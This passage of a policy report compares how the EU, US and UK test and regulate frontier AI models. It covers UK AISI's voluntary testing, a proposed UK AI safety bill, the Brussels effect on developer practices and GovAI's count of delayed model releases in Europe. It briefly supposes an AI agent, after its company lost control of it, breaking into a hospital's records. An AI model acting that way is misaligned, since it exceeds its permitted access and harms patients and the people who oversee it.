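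In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, said there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even incident reporting might apply only to the victims. A hospital would then have to report that an AI agent had broken into its records, but the company that lost control of the agent would not have to report anything. The hospital may not even know that the intruder was an AI agent.

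Her institute had already proposed a dedicated regulator as an alternative in July, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The regulator would be able to compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm.

The UK government has increased AISI's funding more than its powers. In October it announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At the end of November Prime Minister Andy Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The cyber bill will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but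 the Prime Minister announced no duty on developers to submit their models.

### What the parliamentary committee wants

On 18 November, the day Newsom published California's recommendations, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reached similar conclusions. The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, praises AISI but says that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and the government disagree about a model's safety. It lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including no official definition of acceptable risk and no special protection against irreversible releases, such as the publication of a model's weights.

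The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the technology law society SCL, whose summary SCL published, the bill would create a regulator separate from AISI. It could:

- require independent checks of a developer's safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or prohibit a model's release;
- suspend a service whose risks the developer cannot control.

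Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. This division makes sense because developers may be more open with scientists who cannot fine them, and voters can vote out a minister who sets the limits.

A power to pause training would go beyond the powers EU law clearly provides, since the AI Act exempts most research before a model reaches the market. It would also be hard for Britain to use because, as the committee acknowledges, companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. The regulator could pause a training run at a British site, but its realistic threat against a run in Texas would be to keep the finished model off the British market.

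The government normally has two months to answer a committee report and had not published a formal reply by 6 December. That day Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds gave an informal one on the BBC, which Nation.Cymru reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. The head of the intelligence service MI6 had just said that developers must allow independent testing. Reynolds replied that Britain could lose access to the models if it forced them to. He said that having rules with "no one to regulate" would be as bad as having the companies and no rules.

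### Is voluntary testing a good bargain?

The best evidence for Britain's approach is AISI's quick assessment of Mythos Preview in April 2026. EU bodies had nothing comparable, despite having a much stronger law behind them. The Commission could not demand access to a model until August, and lawyers still dispute whether it can demand access to an unreleased one. AISI can test an unreleased model as soon as the developer agrees to share it, without settling that legal question, and the developer can fix what it finds before anyone is harmed.

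Much of this success came from the testers' skill. The EU's law did not prevent the AI Office from hiring experienced testers, so a country could have both such a law and a good laboratory. The comparison therefore shows the value of a good laboratory more clearly than the value of letting companies refuse testing.

The September interruption shows the weakness of voluntary access. The White House interrupted AISI's work with a request to two companies, which required no law or published decision. AISI had no right of access to enforce and no way to appeal. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill may also hesitate to criticise them in public. AISI is less exposed to this pressure than a private auditor because taxpayers pay its staff, but it still needs developers to give it access to their next models.

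Reynolds is right that a British law could make access worse. The UK has about 69 million people, less than a sixth of the EU's population, so a developer could skip it more easily. But the events of September support him less than he suggests, because Britain lost access without having any law that compelled testing. A power to compel testing wouldn't have solved the problem, since Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to choose between British law and their own government's request.

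His objection is much stronger against some of the committee's proposals than others. Forcing a company to hand over an unreleased model might drive it away. A duty to report serious incidents is unlikely to do so, because California already has one and the laboratories are still there. Voluntary testing is a good way for a government to learn about a model, but it gives the government no means of acting if the developer ignores the results.

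### One model under three systems

Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a model that could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus but is poor at hacking. The NSA's tests measure cyber abilities, so the model would not be a "covered frontier model". CAISI might examine its biological knowledge under a separate agreement. SB 53 would require the company, if large enough, to publish an account of how it assessed the risk, but California could not block the release.

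AISI could test the model if the company agreed, and would probably find the problem. The company would then decide what to do about it. If it offered the model in the EU, it would have to assess and reduce the risk of biological weapons, and the Commission could eventually restrict the model or fine the company.

Suppose a model is very capable at hacking but has little knowledge of biology. The American government would probably examine it first, and could limit foreign access before European officials had seen it. The EU would have the clearest legal powers over the model but might test it after both the US and the UK.

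| Question | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may examine a model before release? | No routine official test; the AI Office receives safety reports and can demand access to models the AI Act covers | The NSA and other federal agencies for up to 30 days, and CAISI, all by agreement | AISI, by agreement |
| Can the developer refuse? | No, where the Act applies; fines reach 3% of turnover | Yes, for federal testing; no, for the reports that California requires and New York will require from January 2027 | Yes |
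| What happens if examiners find a danger? | The Commission can require changes, restrict the model or withdraw it | No power to license models; the government has used export controls and negotiation | AISI warns the developer and ministers but cannot delay a release |
| Which dangers count? | Mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and other systemic risks | Cyber abilities under the June order; catastrophic harm under state law | No statutory list; AISI chooses what to test |

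## When European rules change what developers do elsewhere

EU law sets conditions for selling a model in Europe but doesn't oblige the developer to test that model for customers in Texas or Brazil. If the developer changes its practice there too because of the European rule, that is an example of the Brussels effect, which Columbia law professor Anu Bradford described in *The Brussels Effect* (2012).

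*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) describes two forms of the effect. In the *de facto* form, companies apply an EU rule everywhere because one standard is cheaper for them than two. In the *de jure* form, other governments write the rule into their own law, often after companies lobby for it. An exporter that has paid to meet the European standard has a reason to want the same standard at home, where competitors that don't export have avoided the cost.

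### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that companies follow an EU rule outside the EU only if the EU market is large, the regulator is capable, its rules are strict, the rules apply to something that cannot move out of the EU, and making a separate version of the product for the EU costs too much.

**Market size.** Europe's influence on a company depends on how much the company sells there compared with elsewhere. American carmakers sold so few cars in Europe that an EU recycling law hardly affected them, while Japanese and Korean manufacturers adapted to it. Frontier developers are closer to the Japanese and Korean firms because they already have many European users. But Europe has less leverage when computing power is scarce, because a developer that leaves can sell the freed capacity elsewhere.

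The Commission has strong powers over developers but few staff to check their safety work. A company that expects no checks has less reason to change its practices, in Europe or elsewhere.

EU rules cover more dangers than any American law, but they are not the strictest on every point. In July 2026 Illinois adopted a law that will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. METR (2026) explains that the auditor will check whether a company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe, and lists no equivalent audit in the EU's Code of Practice. Bradford anticipated that, when rules are mixed in this way, a company that cannot separate its markets may follow the strictest rule on each point and so do more than any single government requires.

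A bank can avoid a European tax by shifting its trading to New York, but an AI developer can't move its European customers. Moving its laboratory doesn't help either, because most of the duties in the EU's AI Act depend on where the company sells the model. However, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes how easily models cross borders, and cites researchers who expect companies to exploit the Act's geographical limits to serve EU customers without meeting its duties.

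**Some products are too costly to make in two versions.** Bradford calls this "non-divisibility", which can have economic, technical or legal causes. Dow Chemical made all its production comply with EU chemicals law because separate production would have cost too much. Google changed its data practices worldwide because it had trouble isolating European data. When the Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the two American companies could not merge in America alone. Bradford's counterexample is DVDs, because region codes let film distributors choose a different release date for each part of the world.

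### Which parts of a model can have a European version

A frontier model resembles both the chemicals and the DVDs, because the cost of making a second version depends on when the versions split. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call this point a "fork". An early fork, such as a change to the training data, means paying for much of the development twice. A late fork, such as an on-screen notice, costs very little. Tesla forked late when it used a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions only in Europe.

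| Part of the developer's work | Can Europe have its own version? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Only with a second training run | One model worldwide |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Rarely worthwhile, since the results describe the same model everywhere | One set of tests |
| Protection of the weights | Not usefully, since a thief can take them from the least secure site | One level of security |
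| Public safety framework | Yes, but anyone can compare the two | Usually one document |
| Filters and refusals | Yes, at moderate cost | Either |
| Features and data settings | Yes, by checking the user's country | Regional versions |
| Reports to the AI Office | Yes | Europe only |
| Release date | Yes, at almost no cost | Regional dates |

The theory therefore predicts that developers will follow European rules on training, testing and security worldwide, but offer regional versions of most of what users see. Some events already fit the second prediction. OpenAI promised people in the EU a form to opt out of having their data used in training, and xAI blocked Grok's sexualised image edits only where they were illegal.

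A European rule about training data would probably have the most effect elsewhere, because removing a set of books from a finished model normally means retraining it. A testing rule is less certain to have this effect, because a developer that runs only one set of tests can still launch at different times in different places. It could launch in the United States in March, finish the tests that Europe requires in April, and launch in Europe in May. Americans would benefit from any resulting fixes, but only after using the model without them for a month.

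AI developers do not face the legal barrier to splitting the market that existed in the Honeywell case. If the Commission orders a company to withdraw a model, the company can keep selling it in the United States.

### A worked choice

Siegmann and Anderljung divide the company's decision into two questions: whether to stay in the EU and, if so, whether to follow EU rules elsewhere. The answers can depend on different things, as an example with invented numbers shows.

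Suppose a developer has revenue of €5 billion a year, including €500 million from the EU. After running costs it keeps 40% of its EU revenue, or €200 million. Meeting a new EU rule within Europe costs €60 million a year, and any further cost depends on the kind of rule:

- A rule on safety testing costs another €30 million if the developer applies it worldwide. A separate European model would cost another €100 million.
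- A rule against a popular feature costs another €150 million in lost profit if the developer removes the feature worldwide. Switching it off only in Europe costs another €5 million.

| Choice | Yearly result, testing rule | Yearly result, feature rule |
|---|---|---|
| One worldwide process | 200 − 60 − 30 = €110 million | 200 − 60 − 150 = −€10 million |
| Separate EU version | 200 − 60 − 100 = €40 million | 200 − 60 − 5 = €135 million |
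| Leave the EU | €0 | €0 |

The same company would thus follow the testing rule everywhere and the feature rule only in Europe. Under the testing rule, it would leave Europe if its EU revenue fell below €225 million, because 40% of that is €90 million, the full cost of complying worldwide. It would switch to a separate version if applying the rule outside Europe cost more than €100 million. EU revenue doesn't affect the choice to switch, so a large market can keep a company in Europe without changing what it does elsewhere.

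The risk of a fine makes leaving more attractive. The maximum here is 3% of €5 billion, or €150 million. If the developer saw a 25% chance each year of paying the maximum, its expected annual cost would be €37.5 million, and the revenue it needed to stay would rise from €225 million to about €319 million. The Commission calculates the maximum from worldwide turnover, so the risk matters most to a company that sells little in Europe.

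Developers don't publish these costs, so outsiders have to infer them from what companies do.

### The 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote before ChatGPT existed, when the Commission's draft put no duties on model developers. They expected companies to apply parts of the Act worldwide, especially for high-risk products developed once for a global market, such as medical devices. It is too early to test that forecast because the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties.

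They were less sure about general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models. They thought developers might follow EU rules worldwide if compliance required changes to the model itself, if business customers demanded it in contracts, or if it improved a company's reputation. They also pointed out that legislators might regulate these developers directly, and legislators later did.

The companies' published safety frameworks now largely fit what the theory predicts. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which it explains how its practices fit the new laws. The document serves both as the framework that California requires and as the public summary of the one OpenAI wrote under the EU Code. It includes California's measure of catastrophic harm and the Code's category of harmful manipulation. Anthropic likewise uses one Frontier Compliance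 Framework for California's law and "other regulatory requirements".

### Would the companies have acted anyway?

A shared document shows that developers find a single process convenient, but not that Europe caused them to adopt it. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing extreme risks, in September 2023. That was three months before negotiators settled the AI Act's rules for models and almost two years before the Code. The European Parliament had already voted for such rules, so Anthropic may have been preparing for them, but the company also had its own reasons to manage these risks. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, several developers promised to publish safety frameworks.

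Meta is of limited use as a comparison because it must comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the Code. Its safety framework, whose July 2025 version appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), therefore cannot show what a company would do free of European law.

By July 2025, developers already had enough practices in common for *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) to compare them with the Code's safety measures. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) predicted that the Code would push developers towards safer practices. This prediction is more plausible for particular measures than for the existence of safety frameworks, which most leading developers would probably have had without the Code.

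Harmful manipulation allows a better test because, according to METR, the EU Code covers it but the laws of California, New York and Illinois do not. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its own voluntary policy in April 2025, but a year later it included manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators. The Code is the most likely explanation for that inclusion. Anthropic did not list manipulation when it announced its compliance framework in December 2025, but did in a description updated in July 2026. It may have added the category in between or left it out of the announcement.

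The change so far is small. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. European law seems to have led OpenAI to add manipulation to its list of risks, but not yet to develop a test that would benefit users elsewhere.

Legal duties may matter more when a company wants to scale back its commitments. Anthropic says California's law prevents developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grows, and the same argument applies to the EU's law. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a voluntary policy, which they can rewrite freely, alongside the legal document. But California also requires a public framework, so the legal documents would survive even if the EU abolished the Code.

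### Did American states copy the EU?

In August 2025 Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to California's governor about the state's planned rules. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have spared OpenAI duplicate work. It would not have added duties for companies that had signed neither, whereas Bradford's theory would lead one to expect OpenAI to seek EU-style duties for every competitor. California passed its own duties the following month.

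Those duties resemble the Code's, and Siegmann and Anderljung had thought that California was more likely than the federal government to borrow from the EU. But the details suggest other origins. California's computing threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order, not the EU's. IAPP notes that California also defines a reportable incident much more narrowly than the EU does. New York followed California closely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. American legislators may have learned from the Code, but they could have written much the same laws from the companies' existing policies.

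The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the Californian, New York and Illinois laws are together moving American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act. The laws are similar to the Act, but the states did not necessarily copy it. The commentary also predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common American standard wherever their customers are. If they do, an audit required in Illinois could cover models sold in Germany.

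Other governments have copied little from the European rules. CEPA, a Washington think tank, found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. It singles out Peru for two AI laws that resemble the European model, though analysts doubt that Peru has the officials to enforce them.

### The critics

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, by Alex Engler, predicted in 2022, before the Act was adopted, that the law would matter abroad but produce only a limited Brussels effect. Engler expected companies to differ widely in how well they could separate their European business from the rest. A frontier developer can also find this separation easier under some rules than others.

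Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, argues against seeing Europe as the world's rule-setter. Privacy law could build on long-established principles, but nobody yet knows which rules work best for AI. Crum expects governments to try different approaches, watch the results and borrow from one another, a process political scientists call experimentalist governance. He also finds the Act too procedural and open-ended to serve as a finished template.

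The history of safety frameworks supports Crum. METR first proposed what became responsible scaling policies, companies adopted them, and the EU then put many of the same practices into its Code. Later, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample text for developers, drew mainly on that Code. California and Brussels therefore influenced each other, and each step added detail. This is compatible with Virkkunen's own claim, made to the Finnish broadcaster Yle in August 2026, that international players take EU rules into account, so Europe is "helping to set the standards" (Cakirtekin, 2026).

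Crum also describes a criticism by Marco Almada and Anca Radu, who accept that the Act might spread but think this could do harm. They argue that the Act promises to protect fundamental rights using methods designed for product safety, and that countries that copied it would copy that weakness. Their objection applies mainly to uses such as hiring and policing. It is weaker against the rules for frontier models, where the main dangers include weapons and cyberattacks.

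Some critics think American policy now shapes European rules. In 2025 CEPA asked whether Europe's debate about pausing the Act was a "Washington effect", in which American deregulation pushes Brussels to loosen its rules. The Omnibus gives this view some support, but it left the duties on frontier developers in place. A bigger threat to the Brussels effect may come from American states. Companies that run one worldwide process design it around the strictest rules, so if California and Illinois keep tightening theirs, these companies may design around state rules instead of European ones.

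## Which models reach European users, and how late

Developers can very easily set a separate release date for Europe, so European rules will probably affect release dates before they affect the models themselves. People often describe the result by saying a product "isn't available in Europe", which can mean at least four things.

### Four outcomes and two routes

Some AI products reach the EU later than the United States (a delay), and others never arrive (a non-release). Until a product launches in the EU, a delay looks the same as a non-release, so any count of the two depends on when it is made. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, reached Europe nine months after their American launch. In April 2025 they were available in only eight member states, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. A count made then would have recorded a delay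 in those eight countries and a non-release in the other 19.

Other products arrive, on time or late, with features removed. Meta's assistant, for instance, could answer only text questions when it reached the EU in 2025. A developer can also exclude the EU by licence. It publishes the model's weights online, where Europeans can download them, but gives people or companies in the EU no right to use them or build on them.

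A model's app and its API, the interface for other companies' software, can also reach Europe at different times. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, and European developers could use it through the API that day. Anthropic opened its own web app to the EU 71 days later, on 14 May. Until then, Europeans who weren't developers could use the model only if another company had built it into a product available to them.

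### What the 2026 study counted

The broadest count is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published in June 2026. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States.

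About nine in ten releases reached the EU without a delay. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute writes that data protection rules are "stalling AI adoption", but the researchers counted releases and did not measure how many Europeans used the models.

The reported total of 68 delays and non-releases almost certainly counts the EU and the UK separately, because 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which makes 67. A model delayed or withheld in both markets would therefore be counted twice. If most of the models affected in the UK were also affected in the EU, the number of different models is well below 68.

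The 11% figure includes both short waits and permanent absences. The 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus matters more than most because it was then the most capable model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. British users never had to wait for the top-ranked model on that index.

Meta's assistant reached the EU 18 months after the United States, according to TechRepublic. Muse, a newer Meta product that can shop and send emails for its user, came out in the United States on 8 September 2026, according to The News International's *Mark Zuckerberg brings AI-powered shopping to UK with Muse*. It came out in Britain in late November.

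| Product | Market | Wait after the US launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, API | EU | None |
| Claude 3 Opus, web app | EU | 71 days |
| Muse | UK | About 11 weeks |
| AI Overviews | Eight EU countries | 9 months |
| Meta AI | EU | 18 months |

These are well-known cases, and the press is more likely to report a long delay than a short one, so the typical delay is probably shorter.

Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. These were the highest rates of the four companies, and they raise the overall average. If Meta had made a fifth of the 375 releases, it would account for about 20 of the 41 EU cases, and the other three companies' combined rate would be about 7%.

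Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the researchers found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK. This finding does not cover models released only to selected organisations, or the US government's later restrictions on two Anthropic models. The researchers suggest that delays declined because companies had built better legal departments and had more to gain from selling widely, and because regulators had explained how data protection law applies to language models.

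Even the finding for early 2026 depends on what counts as a release. *'Muse Spark' will power Meta AI assistant on app and web* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that when Meta introduced its model Muse Spark in April, American users got the updated assistant first. The finding can still be right if Europeans could use the model itself and waited only for new features around it.

### How the researchers assigned causes

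The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases (82%) mainly, though not necessarily only, to regulation. Nine cases had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or a product that wasn't ready, and the remaining three fell into neither group.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies wanted to train on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seem to have faced more obstacles than text models, probably because a face or voice can identify someone even without a name.

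Public sources are a weak guide to motives because they often repeat what the company chose to say. A company short of chips may prefer to blame EU regulation, which would overstate regulation's role. One with a doubtful legal position may prefer to say that its product needs more work, which would understate it. The figure of 56 is best read as the number of cases in which regulation is the most plausible public explanation.

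*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed any model. But the Act's duties for model providers applied only in the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet fine providers for breaching them. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned enforcement could create barriers later.

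### What the British comparison can show

Britain kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU but has no AI Act. If the Act were keeping models out of the EU, some models should be available in Britain but not there. The gap between 11% and 7% might seem to measure that effect.

The gap between the EU and Britain amounts to about 15 releases, and the AI Act is only one of many differences between the two markets that could explain it. The EU has 24 official languages, while an American product needs little translation for Britain. The EU also has national data protection authorities that must agree with one another, and the Digital Markets Act, which doesn't apply in Britain. Most of the period had passed before the AI Act placed any duty on model providers.

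The 7% is more informative than the gap because it shows that companies held models back from the UK, which has no AI Act. Repealing the Act would therefore not have removed all the delays. UK and EU data protection laws are so similar that the wording of the GDPR alone cannot explain why the EU waited more often. The GovAI researchers think the likely reason is that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and were slower to clarify what it meant for language models.

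In autumn 2024, for example, OpenAI launched ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users speak with the model, in Britain but not, at first, in the EU. Davies (2024), writing for Euronews, suggests that OpenAI may have held it back because of worries about the GDPR. If so, OpenAI was worried more about how the EU's authorities would interpret the law than about its text, which it also faced in Britain.

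The comparison could also understate the effect of EU rules. A company that plans for Europe as one region may hold a product back from Britain because of a regulatory problem in Ireland. The EU's larger market works in the other direction, since it gives a developer more reason to put up with regulatory difficulties.

### How Meta AI's European launch stopped

Meta AI is Meta's assistant in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator under the GDPR, that it wanted to train its language models on public posts by adults in the EU. From 22 May it sent Europeans more than two billion notifications linking to an objection form, according to Meta's own account of the dispute, *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024).

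Meta relied on "legitimate interests" instead of asking for permission. This legal basis allows an organisation to use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The privacy group NOYB objected, and Wolters Kluwer's *Meta’s AI Arriving in Europe* describes its request that regulators use an urgent procedure to stop the processing.

On 14 June Meta paused the training and announced that it could not launch the assistant in Europe for the time being. It said that without local data Europeans would get "a second-rate experience". Ireland's Data Protection Commission had asked only for the pause. It welcomed that step in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), which does not mention the assistant. NOYB replied to Meta the same day that it could bring its AI to Europe by asking users for valid consent.

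In September the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for a formal opinion on AI models, which the board delivered in December. Meanwhile, Meta launched the assistant in Britain in October, along with Brazil, the Philippines and several other countries, as TechRadar's *Meta AI can imagine anything… except operating in the EU* reports.

Meta AI reached the EU in March 2025 as part of a launch in 41 European countries. According to Engadget's *Meta AI is coming to Europe this week*, it worked in six European languages and handled only text, though Meta hoped to reach "parity with the US" over time. McKay, in *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*, adds that Meta had not trained it on any EU user data. Meta was due to begin training on European posts on 27 May.

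Nine months before the launch, Meta had given a lack of data as its reason for not launching, yet it eventually launched without that data. Part of the wait was therefore evidently a choice. But Meta could reply that a text-only assistant was the second-rate product it had wanted to avoid, and that the law remained unclear in the meantime. The board's opinion covered the use of AI models as well as their training, and Meta launched about three months after the opinion appeared. Regulation was probably the main cause of the delay, but that does not mean a regulator had forbidden the launch.

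### A licence that excluded European developers

In July 2024, a month after halting its assistant, Meta announced that it would not release its next multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* quotes the company's reason, the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Because Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, it carried out the decision through the terms of use.

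Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the usual rights to these "multimodal" models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The same restriction appears in the policies for Llama 3.2 and 3.3. It does not apply to the end users of a finished product. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains what this means in practice, which the table applies to Munich and California:

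| Who wants to use the model | Permission |
|---|---|
| A start-up based in Munich | No |
| Someone who lives in Munich, for a private project | No |
| A Californian company, using its own engineers in Munich | Yes |
| A separate Munich company that belongs to the Californian one | No |
| A customer in Munich who buys the Californian company's product | Yes, as a user of the product |

European developers therefore lost much more than European users. A Californian company could hire programmers in Munich, build a product on Llama 4 and sell it to a European start-up's customers, while the start-up itself could not use the model.

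The clause is hard to defend as a way to protect Europeans, because the model still reaches them through other companies' products. It makes more sense as a way to reduce Meta's own legal risk by leaving others to bring the model into the EU. The clause also came to matter more, because Llama 3.2 included small text-only models that Europeans were free to use, while the Llama 4 models Meta published in April 2025 could all process images.

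Meta's newer Muse Spark model, from April 2026, is closed, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), so developers cannot download it in Europe or anywhere else. In July Meta dropped the restriction on EU developers from its API terms, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. The older Llama licences still contain the restriction. A German start-up can therefore now use Meta's newer models on Meta's servers, but it still has no right to run Llama 4 on its own servers.

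### Do companies delay releases to press regulators?

Davies reports that some experts see the delays as a way to pressure European policymakers. This is plausible, because a company that withholds a popular product can blame Brussels, and voters and start-ups may then complain to their governments.

Meta's conduct fits this best. In a post the company published while the Irish regulator was considering its plans, Fratta wrote that "Europe is at a Crossroads" and asked whether Europeans would have equal access to AI. The licence excluded software developers, a small but vocal group. Meta also held back the assistant, although the regulator had objected only to the training.

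The case of Apple is less clear. It launched its Apple Intelligence features late in the EU, citing fears that the Digital Markets Act would force it to open its system to others. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, wrote that the connection between those concerns and the delay "remains unclear". It was hard to tell from outside whether Apple was sincerely worried about the law or using the delay as a negotiating tactic. Apple was reportedly working with the Commission on a solution at the time, and the features arrived the following spring.

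The timing of releases across the industry counts against pressure on lawmakers as a general explanation for withholding models. GovAI found that none of the four companies' public releases in early 2026 skipped Europe or arrived there late. Yet that was an excellent time to withhold models if the main aim was to change the law, because Parliament and the Council were negotiating the AI Omnibus and companies had already lobbied for two years' relief from the rules on models. The companies had other ways to lobby, and by then withholding models would have meant losing paying customers to competitors.

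The wish to put pressure on regulators may still have influenced individual decisions. A legal department may advise caution, and a lobbyist may then use the resulting delay to argue against the rules. This would matter for GovAI's count, because a company that wants to press regulators will name regulation as the cause.

### Models that regulators cannot keep out

DeepSeek presented the opposite problem in January 2025. The Chinese company released its R1 model on 20 January. R1 was cheap to run and nearly as good as the leading American models, and DeepSeek's app quickly became very popular. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data the app collected and where it stored them. The companies behind the app replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians'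 data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

The Garante had used a similar order against ChatGPT in 2023. The order against DeepSeek could restrict the app but not the model, because DeepSeek had published R1's weights under a licence that permits almost any use. A company in Milan could still download the model and run it on its own computers, or rent it from a cloud provider.

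Banning the app deals with much of the risk to users' conversations, because the app sends their questions to DeepSeek, while a copy of the model running in Milan need not send anything to China. The ban does nothing about personal data that DeepSeek may have used in training, or about dangerous things the model may be able to do, because every copy has the same abilities.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) tried persuasion. In autumn 2026 it announced that ten developers had improved their data protection practices or agreed to do so. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* lists DeepSeek among them, which suggests that a company that had denied being subject to European law could still find it worthwhile to deal with a European regulator. But the commitments cover how DeepSeek develops models in future, and cannot change copies that people already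 have.

Open models also limit how long anyone can keep an ability away from Europeans. In June, CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, estimated that open models take about six months to match the best closed ones. A European hospital or criminal that cannot get a closed model may therefore be able to use an open one with similar abilities within months. CEPS sees those months as time for defenders to prepare, if they get access to the closed model early enough.

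Meta's licence probably also made Chinese models more attractive. It barred a start-up in Munich from building on Llama 4, but the start-up could use an image-reading model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which had no such restriction.

### What delay costs and what it prevents

How much Europeans lose from a delay depends on how many people would have used the model, how long they waited, and how much better it was than the best available alternative. The number of late models is therefore a poor measure of the loss. Suppose a million Europeans would have valued a new app at €5 a month more than the best alternative. In a 71-day delay, they would lose about €12 million in value. If a competitor offered something just as good, they would lose almost nothing.

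By this measure, most of the delays to consumer chatbots probably did little harm. People who could not use Meta AI in 2024 could use ChatGPT, which was also free. The harm is greater for a developer who has designed a product around a model and must rebuild it, and greater still when no substitute exists, as with the models that are best at finding security flaws. Delay can also weaken competition, because companies already in the market gain users who may not switch later.

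John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider delayed access when they design and apply AI rules. Civil society groups quoted by TechRepublic responded to complaints about late products by saying that safety comes first. The two positions are compatible if regulators can explain what people gained from the delay.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what changed between the pause and the start of training: clearer notices, a simpler objection form inside the apps, more time to use it, and measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter what the models produce. Meta also had to report later on whether the safeguards worked. These changes helped people who did not want Meta to use their posts, but Meta still did not have to ask for consent, and people who missed the notifications gained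 much less.

The ICO obtained comparable promises without keeping the products off the market. Developers agreed to update their privacy policies and supply evidence that their safeguards worked, according to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026). The regulator had found vague statements about training data and little proof that companies needed all the personal data they collected. Many of the models had been in use for years by then, so people in Britain got earlier access but went without some protections in the meantime.

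British authorities intervened before Muse launched in the UK. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* reports that Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme with the ICO and changed its terms after talks with the competition authority. Just before the launch, Reuters reported that Meta employees had seen the agent send a message containing random bank balances and remind someone to answer a private message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Meta appears to have fixed the bug behind most of these problems. An eleven-week wait is easier to justify for software that can read someone's email and spend their money than for a chatbot that only answers questions.

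## Whether regulation affects where laboratories do research

A developer can change a release date with almost no effort. Moving a research team is much harder, because some of its members will resign rather than go. Critics of EU regulation still warn that strict rules will drive AI research out of Europe. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Strict rules raise the cost of doing research in a place.
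2. A laboratory avoids that cost by moving.
3. The saving is worth more than what the place offers, such as skilled people, computing power, cheap energy, capital or closeness to headquarters.
4. Laboratories therefore do their research elsewhere.

For the AI Act, the second premise is the weakest.

### What a laboratory saves by moving

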